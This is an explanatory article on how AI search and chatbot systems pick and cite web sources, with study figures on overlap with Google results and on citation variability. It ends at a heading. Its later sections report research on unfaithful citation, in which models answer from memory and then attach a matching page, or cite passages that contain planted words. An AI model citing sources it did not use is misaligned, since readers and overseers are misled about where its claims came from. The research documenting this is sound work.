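# How AI question-answering systems choose and cite sources, and how people judge their accuracy

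## What a cited answer promises the reader

A direct-answer system is software that answers questions in writing, usually with links to web pages, instead of returning only a list of pages. The most widely seen example is AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places on its results page for some searches. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Perplexity do something similar in a conversation. Each combines a large language model, a program that writes text using patterns learned in training, with a web search that supplies the model with current pages.

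With an ordinary list of search results, Google picks the order, but the reader chooses which pages to open and which to believe. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes AI search as a shift from navigation to synthesis, in which the reader gets a single text and may never learn that the pages behind it disagreed. People also open fewer pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

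A chatbot that answers from memory gives the reader even less to inspect. Its reply is based on what the model learned in training, so there is no page to open, and it can't draw on events after training ended. *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the cited answer as a cross between a search engine and this kind of chatbot. The distinction applies to individual answers more than to products, because ChatGPT can answer one question from memory and search the web for the next. Often the links are the only visible sign of which it did.

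An AI system produces a cited answer in four steps. It rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries (query rewriting), then searches for pages and passes text from them to the language model (retrieval). The model writes an answer, and the system attaches links to it, either during the writing or afterwards. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, breaks one request into many related searches before it writes a single response. Any step can go wrong. The search may miss the best page, the model may misread a good one, or the system may attach a link to an unrelated sentence. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports on a document Google published in November 2026 about how it selects the links.

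Direct answers are older than language models. Google's featured snippets, which date from 2014, copied a passage from one web page and linked to that page, so the link almost always supported the text. Generated text may say things that the cited pages don't. Perplexity and YouChat released chatbots with citations in December 2022, and Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023. By May 2023, Stanford HAI had reported on a test of four such engines, in which citations fully supported only about half of the generated statements. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT that October. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found AI Overviews in 7 countries the first year and 229 the second.

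### How many people see these answers

Google has the largest audience. In May its chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion. The Gemini app has since passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Perplexity is far smaller, though worldwide figures are hard to find. In India, where a telecoms company had given its customers a free year of the paid version, the app had about 14 million monthly users in July, according to CFi.CN's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026).

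These counts are not directly comparable because one covers a week and the other a month, as EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* points out. Google has also not disclosed how far the audiences of AI Overviews and AI Mode overlap. OpenAI's total includes people who use ChatGPT to draft letters or write code and never see a citation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI's own research acknowledges duplicates from multiple accounts and devices, so the total may also count some people twice. More importantly, people choose to open ChatGPT, whereas an AI Overview appears in the middle of an ordinary search, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realise a machine wrote it.

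How often Google shows an AI Overview depends heavily on what people type. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a US location in March and April 2026, and an AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. A year earlier, Aral and colleagues had found one for 67% of their US queries. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two sets of queries were very different. Trending searches are mostly names and short phrases, while the older set drew on several collections of real searches, one of them made up of questions. For queries phrased as questions, the rates were much closer, at 64.7% in the 2026 study and 74% in 2025 across the seven countries that had AI Overviews first. Someone who asks Google a full question will probably get a generated answer more often than not.

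Google's products are also becoming less distinct. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. A month later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that longer answers were pushing the ordinary results further down the page.

### Four properties that a link does not guarantee

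A link beside a sentence implies that the linked page confirms the sentence. Readers can easily assume it also means that the sentence is true, that the system learned it from that page, and that the page deserves belief. These are separate matters, and it helps to have a word for each. They apply to claims, where a claim is a single checkable statement taken from an answer.

*Accuracy* means the claim is true, regardless of what it cites. *Support* means the cited page states or implies the claim. *Citation faithfulness* means the model used the cited page to produce the claim, rather than attaching the page afterwards. *Source quality* is how reliable the page or website is, regardless of whether it supports the claim.

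Any one of the four promises can fail while the other three hold. Suppose somebody asks how long the Ostrey footbridge is, an invented bridge whose true length is 212 metres.

| What the reader sees | The linked page | Where the model got the figure | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is 221 metres long." | The city engineers' page on the finished bridge, on which a typing slip has turned 212 into 221 | That page | Accuracy |
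| "The bridge is 212 metres long." | A city engineers' page from before construction, with 212 metres as the planned length | That page | Support |
| "The bridge is 212 metres long." | The city engineers' page on the finished bridge, with the correct figure | The model's memory; the system found a matching page afterwards | Citation faithfulness |
| "The bridge is 212 metres long." | An anonymous travel site that copies figures without checking them and happens to have this one right | That page | Source quality |

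The planned length is the subtle case because the model took a correct number from a reliable page, but a reader who follows the link will not find the claim there. Builders depart from plans, so a page about the plan neither states nor implies how long the finished bridge is.

Three of the four answers are word for word the same, so close reading can't tell them apart. A reader who opens the link will see the travel site, and a careful one will also catch the word "planned". The typing slip is harder to catch because everything about the page looks right, and only a second source would reveal it. Nothing on the screen shows that a model worked from memory. Nelson Liu, the Stanford researcher who led the 2023 test of four engines, told Stanford HAI that it was unclear how often the models relied on retrieved pages and how often they generated their own content.

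The other three properties matter even when an answer is true, partly because readers usually cannot check truth directly. A reader asks for the length of the bridge because they don't know it. The evidence available to them is support from a reliable page, and a claim that is right by luck gives them no grounds for believing the next one. The case for citation faithfulness is weaker, at least for a single claim, because if a good page confirms the figure, it hardly matters to the reader how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters more over many claims, because a system that chooses an answer first and then looks for a matching page will tend to pass over pages that disagree, which makes its links weaker evidence than they appear to be.

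Real errors often violate more than one property at once. Soon after the 2024 launch, Google's system advised people to eat rocks, and reporters traced the advice to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The article did contain the advice, so it supported the answer, but the answer was wrong and the source was poor. Aral and colleagues describe a different kind of error, which the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public had noted, in which Google's answer reversed a study's finding. The answer claimed that, according to studies, women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection, but the study had found the higher risk among women who had opted out of an abortion.

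The abortion case suggests that restricting a system to good websites is not enough to ensure that the cited pages support its claims, because a model can misreport an excellent page. Xu and colleagues tested for this in AI Overviews. They found that the cited pages did not support 11% of claims, and concluded that the quality of a source was largely independent of whether it supported the claim. Better sources are still worth having for other reasons.

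### Why more trust is not better trust

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. A reader's trust is *calibrated* when it is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

Citations can increase a reader's trust and reduce their mistakes without making them better at spotting errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. A reader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones accepts 70% of each, so they accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and reject 24 right ones. The designers then add a row of links, and the reader, reassured, accepts 90% of each. They now accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and reject 8 right ones. Their mistakes, counting both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, fall from 38 to 26, and a questionnaire would show that their trust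 had increased.

With the links, the reader believes four more wrong answers and dismisses sixteen fewer right ones. The links therefore help overall only if believing a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as dismissing a right one. That may well be true for the opening hours of a museum, but it is almost certainly not true for the dose of a medicine.

A second reader also accepts 70 of the 100 answers, but accepts 68 of the right ones and only 2 of the wrong ones, making 14 mistakes in all. This reader accepts as many answers as the first reader did at the start, but is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reader without this skill can still be right about the system's average accuracy, for example by giving every answer an 80% chance of being right, but won't know which fifth of the answers to doubt.

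A cue that goes with being right would help a reader tell the answers apart, but obvious cues such as polished writing can mislead. Stanford HAI reported that in the 2023 test, the statements that seemed most fluent and useful were less likely to be supported by their citations. Clumsy statements, which a model had often pieced together from the wording of web pages, tended to be better supported. The engines tested are long out of date, and the pattern may not hold for current ones.

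The links themselves are another such cue. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding references to AI answers made people trust the answers more, even when the references were incorrect or made up. The effect was stronger among people with less education and among those who did not work in technology. This suggests that people are reassured at least partly by the presence of a link, whatever the linked page contains.

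## Finding and choosing the pages to cite

Before a system rewrites a question or retrieves any pages, it decides whether to write an answer and whether to search the web. Outsiders can directly observe only some of the steps between the question and the links, and have to infer the rest.

### Whether to answer and whether to search

Google first decides whether to show an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues found one for 13.7% of trending queries, which they took from Google Trends' lists of popular searches in 19 topic categories. Every day for 40 days, a program collected the American lists and typed each query into Google from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser so that search history couldn't affect the result. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other queries. The rate was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who". Among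 queries that were not questions, the rate rose with length, from 3.4% for two words to 38.7% for six or more.

The overall figure reflects trending searches more than Google itself, since just over half of the queries were about sport. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary sample in December 2025 and found AI Overviews for 51.5% of 5,000 queries that real users had typed. The rate was only 8.1% for trending queries, and 4.8% for topics that had begun trending within the past five days. They suggest that Google may withhold AI Overviews until sources on the web agree on an answer. In one case that shows why it might, an AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua before the match had taken place. The only cited source that supported this was a satirical Facebook post.

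Phrasing a search as a question seems to matter less than the results for trending searches suggest. Grossman and colleagues ran 1,000 queries both as full questions and as keywords on the same subject, and AI Overviews appeared for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. Wording alone therefore added about 10 percentage points, so much of the 55-point gap among trending searches probably reflects what people ask about when they write a full question. Trending searches may also be a poor guide to how often AI Overviews appear for political queries. Xu and colleagues found them for only 7.5% of trending political queries, which they consider consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive topics. But when Grossman and colleagues asked what individual American politicians were known for, AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of the queries.

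A chatbot must decide whether to search or to answer from memory. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Some of this variation comes from the standing instructions a company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made, so most of the difference between the two came from the models themselves.

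More searching did not reliably produce better answers. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search turned off, and had a judge model score both sets of answers for factuality on a scale up to 5. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50. Claude, which searched most, scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. The judge came within one point of human raters only 67–77% of the time, so I would not conclude much from a gap as small as Claude's.

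How often ChatGPT searches the web also depends on the request. In a small sample of 80 real prompts, Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, found that ChatGPT searched when answering 18 of 23 commercial requests and 2 of 55 informational ones. Tannenbaum's company, Aiso Boost, monitors how visible brands are in AI answers. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, found that ChatGPT searched when answering nearly all of 602 prompts designed for research.

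### Rewriting the question

A system rarely searches for exactly what the user typed. If someone writes a paragraph about a house in Ohio where the internet slows down every evening and asks what to do, the system might search for "best fiber internet Ohio 2026" and "cable internet slow evenings fix". The pages it finds will answer those queries, even if the queries don't reflect what the person wanted.

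Amani and colleagues studied conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts were longer than 20 words, while almost all the search queries the chatbots wrote were shorter than 15. ChatGPT averaged about three queries per prompt, Grok between four and five, and Claude fewer than two. ChatGPT often sent several queries at once, whereas Claude sent one and read the results before writing the next. Many of the words in the first queries came from earlier in the conversation, so two people who type the same question may trigger different searches.

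ChatGPT's search habits also vary by model. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that the ChatGPT website sent to the browser for up to 80 questions, usually run 20 times each, between March and July 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1.06 queries per answer and GPT-5.5 Instant 1.45, and neither ever searched for the user's exact words. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons for longer before it answers, averaged almost 12 queries over about three rounds. Its searches narrowed after the first round, with the share of queries that named a particular website to search rising from 25.1% to 54.7%. When the question was in Chinese, both Instant models searched only in English about two-thirds of the time, which limits the sources a Chinese reader is likely to get.

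Rewriting can also lose information. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared 809 original questions with the queries that six models wrote from them. The original questions found more of the pages known to hold the answer, by 7 to 13 percentage points depending on the model. The models had written all their queries before seeing any results. In another test in the paper, a model that searched step by step found 50.4% of the right pages, while a plain search that returned the same number of pages found 37.1%. Rewriting therefore seems to help most when the model has already seen some results.

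### From 26 pages to three

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) give the fullest account of the remaining steps. Every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, their monitoring platform asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet service and 55 about software that helps architecture and construction firms write proposals. The two resulting collections contain 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

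The platform sent its questions through each company's API, an interface that lets one program call another, rather than through the apps that the public uses. It used two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, along with Perplexity's Sonar. The questions were all commercial, written for organisations that use the platform. The results may not apply to larger models, or to questions about medicine or history.

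An answer and its links do not show which other pages the system considered, so Chen and Koudas replayed the 651 questions through the APIs 13 times, on 11 days up to 7 October. For ChatGPT, the API returned the rewritten queries and a ranked list of pages as well as the answer. ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question, keeping 43% of the user's words and adding the current year to 23% of the queries. It consulted 26 pages on average and cited 3. It was much more likely to cite pages it ranked highly, citing 43.8% of those ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. These figures cover only ChatGPT, because Gemini's API gives no ranked list and Chen and Koudas could not replay Perplexity.

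They then asked why ChatGPT cites some pages of a website far more often than others. How often a page turned up in the replay and how often it ranked in the top five explained 32% of that variation. Fourteen page features, such as length, headings, age and how well the text matched the questions, explained only 2.8%. In the software market the figures were 30% and 10.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

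The 32% shows more about where the choice happens, which is in the search, than about why a page is chosen. A page normally has to turn up in the search before the model can cite it, so how often it appears there will almost inevitably predict citations better than how many headings it has. It is still mostly unknown why some pages rank high in the search. ChatGPT's ranking followed similarity of meaning more closely than shared words, but neither explained much of the order.

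Every one of the 22,315 cited pages in the main replay was on the list that ChatGPT's search had returned. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that, on the systems it covers, the fields that look like a pool of retrieved pages are lists of credited sources. If OpenAI's list is similar, it leaves out some rejected pages, and the perfect match is partly a result of how the list is compiled. The match was also not perfect in the ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues examined, where about 5% of the cited links were not among the recorded search results.

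Rank may also matter less in the ChatGPT app. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Instant cited 19.0% of the pages beyond position 15, and GPT-5.3 Instant cited 24.0%. Both rates are far above 3.5%, although the study defines citations broadly, including supporting pages grouped under a displayed source. Excerpts from cited pages also tended to be longer. For GPT-5.5 Instant, 16.9% of the excerpts from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of those from uncited pages.

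A high-ranked page may be cited because it is better or because the model reads it first. To separate the two, Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order so that each source appeared in every position. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's rate stayed between 57% and 59% in every position. Reading order therefore explains some of ChatGPT's preference for top-ranked pages, but the 17-point gap is too small to explain all of it.

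### Brands the model already knows

What a model learned in training can affect which pages it cites, even before it searches. Chen and Koudas turned search off and asked each model which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. When ChatGPT's model had named a brand from memory, it included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% when it had not. Websites it had named from memory also had 1.6 times the odds of being cited, compared with other websites at the same rank.

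Well-known brands differ from obscure ones in size and press coverage, so these figures alone don't show that the name matters. A controlled experiment tested this more directly by having models rank five products from descriptions of equal length, with the brand names sometimes hidden and sometimes shown. Showing the names changed which products reached ChatGPT's top three about twice as much as simply asking again did, and Gemini's about three times as much. A familiar name didn't always help. With ChatGPT, the cable company Spectrum lost 33 percentage points when its name was shown, while Google Fiber gained 12.

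It can be reasonable for a brand name to affect a ranking, since the name is often real evidence. But in another version of the experiment, the prompt stated that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% of the time under another.

ChatGPT can also name a brand from memory, without citing a page that mentions it. When it mentioned a brand that the question had not named, none of the cited pages named it either 46% of the time. In the software market, where the underlying model had little information about the vendors, ChatGPT's answers depended much more on the pages it found. The odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with about 4 times as high for home internet.

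### Why popular advice to publishers seems to work

Publishers want these links, and since 2023 the effort to win them has been called generative engine optimization (GEO). Zhang and colleagues credit Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues with formalising it. In that early work, Aggarwal's team rewrote pages and measured whether they became more prominent in answers generated from a given set of sources. This test leaves out retrieval, so it can't show whether the rewritten page would have reached the model.

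Consultants often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) or structured data (hidden labels that software can use to identify a page's contents). In the home internet collection, Chen and Koudas found that pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, and pages with structured data had 7.5% more. When they compared pages only with others on the same website, pages with an FAQ block had 3.4% fewer citations and pages with structured data had 5.3% fewer, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

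This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. An invented example with two websites of 100 pages each shows how this can happen.

| | Pages with an FAQ block | Citations per page | Pages without one | Citations per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular website | 80 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Obscure website | 20 | 4 | 80 | 5 |
| Both together | 100 | 16 | 100 | 8 |

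On each website, pages with an FAQ block get one fewer citation than pages without one. But across both websites they average twice as many, because most of them are on the popular website. The real data had a similar but milder imbalance. Among the quarter of websites with the most citations, 43% of pages had an FAQ block, compared with 23% among the quarter with the fewest.

The evidence was stronger for matching the questions that people ask. Among pages of the same website, a title closer in meaning to one of the questions went with about 14% more citations, and a closer paragraph with about 16% more, for a typical difference between pages (one standard deviation). For ChatGPT alone, the title made no difference, perhaps because ChatGPT searches with its own queries instead of the user's. All of these findings are associations. Nobody tested FAQ blocks by adding them to randomly chosen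 pages, so they may still have a small benefit. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of a cited page's content ended up in the answer, and found slightly less from pages in question-and-answer form than from others.

### How far the sources match ordinary Google results

Google describes AI Overviews as backed by top web results. Published figures seem to conflict on how often the sources that AI systems cite also appear in Google's ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query, so most were there. Chen and Koudas found that fewer than 1% of the pages cited through the APIs were in Google's top ten for the question as typed.

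Part of the conflict comes from whether matches are counted by website or by page. If Google's results link to one page of a hospital's website and the AI Overview links to another, the websites match but the pages don't. The number of results counted also matters. The first pages of results that Xu and colleagues captured had about 32 links on average, many to social media and video sites. Those links covered 70.2% of the cited websites, while the top ten alone covered 48.0%. Kirsten and colleagues similarly found that 53% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were outside the top ten, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026).

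Grossman and colleagues compared the individual pages cited in AI Overviews with those in ordinary search results for 11,500 queries. The two lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.18, which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each list had about nine pages, so they typically shared two or three, or roughly 30% of the pages that the AI Overview cited.

| System and date | What was compared | Google results used | Share found there |
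|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, March–April 2026 (Xu and colleagues) | Cited websites | Whole first page | 70.2% |
| The same | Cited websites | Top 10 | 48.0% |
| AI Overviews, December 2025 (Grossman and colleagues) | Cited pages | First page | Roughly 30% |
| ChatGPT app, GPT-5.5 Instant, 2026 (Jiang and colleagues) | Websites cited in any of 20 runs | First five pages | 22.8% |
| The same | Pages cited in any of 20 runs | First five pages | 6.4% |
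| ChatGPT API, GPT-5.4 nano, 2026 (Chen and Koudas) | Websites of retrieved pages | Top 50 for the system's own queries | 51% |
| The same | Retrieved pages | Top 50 for the system's own queries | 3% |

In every study that measured both, websites matched far more often than individual pages. In the table, AI Overviews also match Google's ordinary results more closely than ChatGPT does, which is unsurprising for a Google product. Query rewriting can't explain the low 3% overlap for ChatGPT's API, because it was measured against Google's results for the queries ChatGPT itself wrote.

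Publishers who test through OpenAI's API also don't see the same sources as people who use the ChatGPT app. Jiang and colleagues put the same questions to both, 20 times each, with comparable models. For GPT-5.5, the full set of sources returned by the API included only 22.5% of the pages that the app cited. Adding five pages of Google results raised this to 26.2%. Some of the mismatch is ordinary variation between runs.

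Gemini's results are harder to explain. Although Gemini searches with Google, Chen and Koudas found only 5.6% of its cited pages in Google's top ten for its own queries. Grossman and colleagues also used an API, with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their similarity score of 0.16 implies that roughly a quarter of its pages were on Google's first page. The kind of question probably matters, since the score fell to 0.08 for shopping queries, but even that implies more overlap than Chen and Koudas found. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that Gemini overlapped with Google's top 100 more than the other AI systems tested.

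Low overlap also occurs between ordinary search engines. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The two scored 0.14, lower than the 0.23 for Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews. AI systems often cite different pages from one another. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, gave 15 commercial prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June, and 85% of the paired comparisons had no cited page in common.

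### How much the citations change

The same system can also cite different sources when given the same query twice. Grossman and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment, with the same device type and location. The two sets of ordinary results had a similarity of 0.78, and the two sets of AI Overview sources had a similarity of 0.66. Gemini, asked twice, scored 0.46. For lists of equal length, these scores mean that about 88%, 80% and 63% of the links were the same. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", changed AI Overviews about twice as much as ordinary results. When the sources changed, the text of the answer tended to change too.

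ChatGPT varies more. In the app, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved 132 different pages per question over 20 runs, and 44.5% of them appeared only once. In the API replay by Chen and Koudas, two runs on the same day had a similarity of 0.15 for cited pages and 0.027 for the search queries used to find them. Sielinski, who works for the marketing-data company IQRush, compared the websites cited for the same shopping queries on nine consecutive days in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026). The typical similarity was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.3 to 0.4 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity.

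Single answers are hard to predict, but over many runs some pages tend to be cited more than others. Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days of their 90-day collection, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.82. Which pages are cited more also changes over time. When Chen and Koudas compared two-week periods that began two weeks apart, 40% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website was common to both periods. When the periods began ten weeks apart, the share was only 14%. For Gemini it fell from 47% to 29%, and for Perplexity from 22% to zero.

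A one-off test can't distinguish noise from a lasting change. Suppose a system consistently cites a page in 30% of its answers to a question. Someone who checks once in June and once in July has a 42% chance of getting different results, and may conclude that the page has gained or lost its place. Asking many different questions once each only partly solves this problem. In one of Sielinski's samples of about 200 queries, the website Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World 6.0%. The plausible ranges were 5.5–12.5% and 4.0–8.0%, so Tom's Guide might not really have been ahead.

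In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) recommend reporting a distribution over repeated measurements. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* advises asking each question at least twice each time, to estimate how much of a later difference is noise, and continuing over a long period to measure drift. Even a careful tester can measure the wrong model. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT switched to a different model without notice, after 14 successful runs in one and 16 in the other.

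## Attaching citations to the sentences of an answer

After a model has read its pages, the system has to link them to the sentences of the answer. Suppose a model answers a question about the invented Ostrey footbridge with "The Ostrey footbridge is 212 metres long. It opened in 2019." The model used two pages. A page by the city engineers gives the length but no date. A newspaper report has the headline "Ostrey footbridge opens, May 2019", but its text says only that the mayor cut the ribbon "this morning". Systems attach links in three main ways, and each can go wrong on this answer.

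### Three ways to attach a link

The most direct way is for the model to write the citations itself. It receives numbered pages and generates a marker or link after a sentence just as it generates words. OpenAI's current documentation for its web search tool describes links inside the text, along with data that give each cited page's address and title and the link's position in the answer. The typical failure is a badly placed marker. For example, if the model ends the bridge answer with a single marker for the engineers' page, which doesn't give the date, a reader can't tell whether the marker covers both sentences.

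This ambiguity also affects researchers. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten models for *Verified Misguidance*. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity returned markers in the text, so the researchers treated the two sentences around each marker as the cited passage. Systems can also attach several markers to the wrong words. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the research term for answering from retrieved pages. Asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma, a system cited three documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, and none for the answer, "three months".

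Another method adds citations after the model has finished writing. A search program looks for a passage that matches each sentence. *MedCite* (2025) describes a version for medical questions, in which a model writes an answer without citations and a separate program then finds a few PubMed articles for each statement. The method works with any model, and the links always lead to real documents. But a sentence is often unclear without the ones around it. A program that looks up "It opened in 2019" may attach a page about the Ostrey public library, which opened that year, when "it" refers to something else.

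Google's format is harder to classify. According to Seo and colleagues, its programming interface returns citations as structured data that link one or two sentences of the answer to a web address. The data shows which words each citation covers, but not whether Google matched them to the source while writing the answer or afterwards.

The third way returns exact quotations. Anthropic's *Citations*, the current documentation for its Claude models, describes a system that divides each supplied document into sentences. The model gives the location of the sentences it cites, and software copies the text from there, so the quotation is always genuine. Anthropic says the feature never points to a document or location that the developer did not supply. Developers can also use this method on search results they pass to the model.

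A genuine quotation may not support the whole claim. Anthropic's system shows the model a document's title but can't quote from it. If the newspaper's headline contains the year and is stored as the title, the model can write "It opened in 2019", but the best quotation available is about a mayor cutting a ribbon "this morning". The system may then attach that sentence, which doesn't include the year, or attach nothing. Anthropic warns developers who extract data this way to check that every value has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one.

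The best method is unclear and may depend on the model. Anthropic reports that its feature found more of the right citations, and fewer wrong ones, than asking a model to cite, but this was the company's own test. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compared a baseline with attaching citations afterwards, on biomedical and other expert questions. With a Qwen model, attaching citations afterwards lowered the score for naming the right document from 58 to 49 out of 100 but raised the score for finding the right passage from 6 to 24. With a Gemma model, the document score rose from 37 to 43 and the passage score fell from 29 to 21.

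### When the model already knew the answer

With any of these methods, the cited page may support a sentence without having contributed to it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany has already read thousands of texts about Berlin, so it may answer from memory and then cite one of its web pages because it gives the same answer.

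By one definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the cited page, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on the statement. Most evaluations test only whether the page supports the statement. Causal effect is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened with a different page.

The method of attaching citations affects how likely they are to identify the sources the model used. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, since the matching program has no information about how the model arrived at the sentence. Such a citation may still link to a page the model used, but only by chance. A model that cites as it writes could be reporting the sources it used, but nothing ensures that it does. Quotations don't solve the problem either. Anthropic promises passages that support each claim, but not that the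 model used them to write it. OpenAI's documentation goes further in one place and describes the positions of its links as showing "where those sources were used", but a link's position can't confirm that the model used the source there.

### Planting words in the wrong page

One way to test faithfulness is to change the passages a model is given and see whether its citations change. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents, on questions from real web searches that Wikipedia could answer. The model received five passages per question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then copied a few of the cited words, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and ran the model again. Those words alone gave the model no good reason to cite the altered passage.

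The model often cited the altered passage anyway. Among the answers that repeated the original statement, it did so 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the passage was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The paper's summary describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but that figure is for passages the researchers had altered to attract a citation. It doesn't mean that more than half of the citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

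*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports much lower rates from a later test of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers added four words from the model's answer to a relevant passage it had not cited. The model then cited that passage instead for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

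Khan and Bhuyan also worked out how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words, a comparison missing from the original test. In their main version, the model never cited the passage for that claim without those words. The comparison matters more for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. All of these passages were cited without planting, and 79–90% of them appeared somewhere among the new answer's citations after planting, so the 79–90% figure is not evidence that planting caused the citations.

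They then repeated the test on three search agents built from the same Qwen model, which developers had trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None of the three gave more honest citations, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web-page questions. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed a small benefit. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to search.

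Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the planting test's results. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the claim's words, so citing it might count as following instructions. This explanation is not very convincing in the Ledger case, because the planted fragment stops before naming the role, but they did not check by hand how often it applies. More fundamentally, the test shows how a model chooses a citation, not where the answer came from. The Qwen model may well have drawn its answer about Ledger from the actor's article and then cited the wrong passage.

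*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests how this could happen inside a model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to start a citation. That tendency depended a lot on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal representation of its own answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that the decision to cite can be made in parallel with the answer rather than based on it. The study covers only one small model answering one-fact questions, but its results are consistent with the way citations followed a few planted words.

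### Changing the fact on the page

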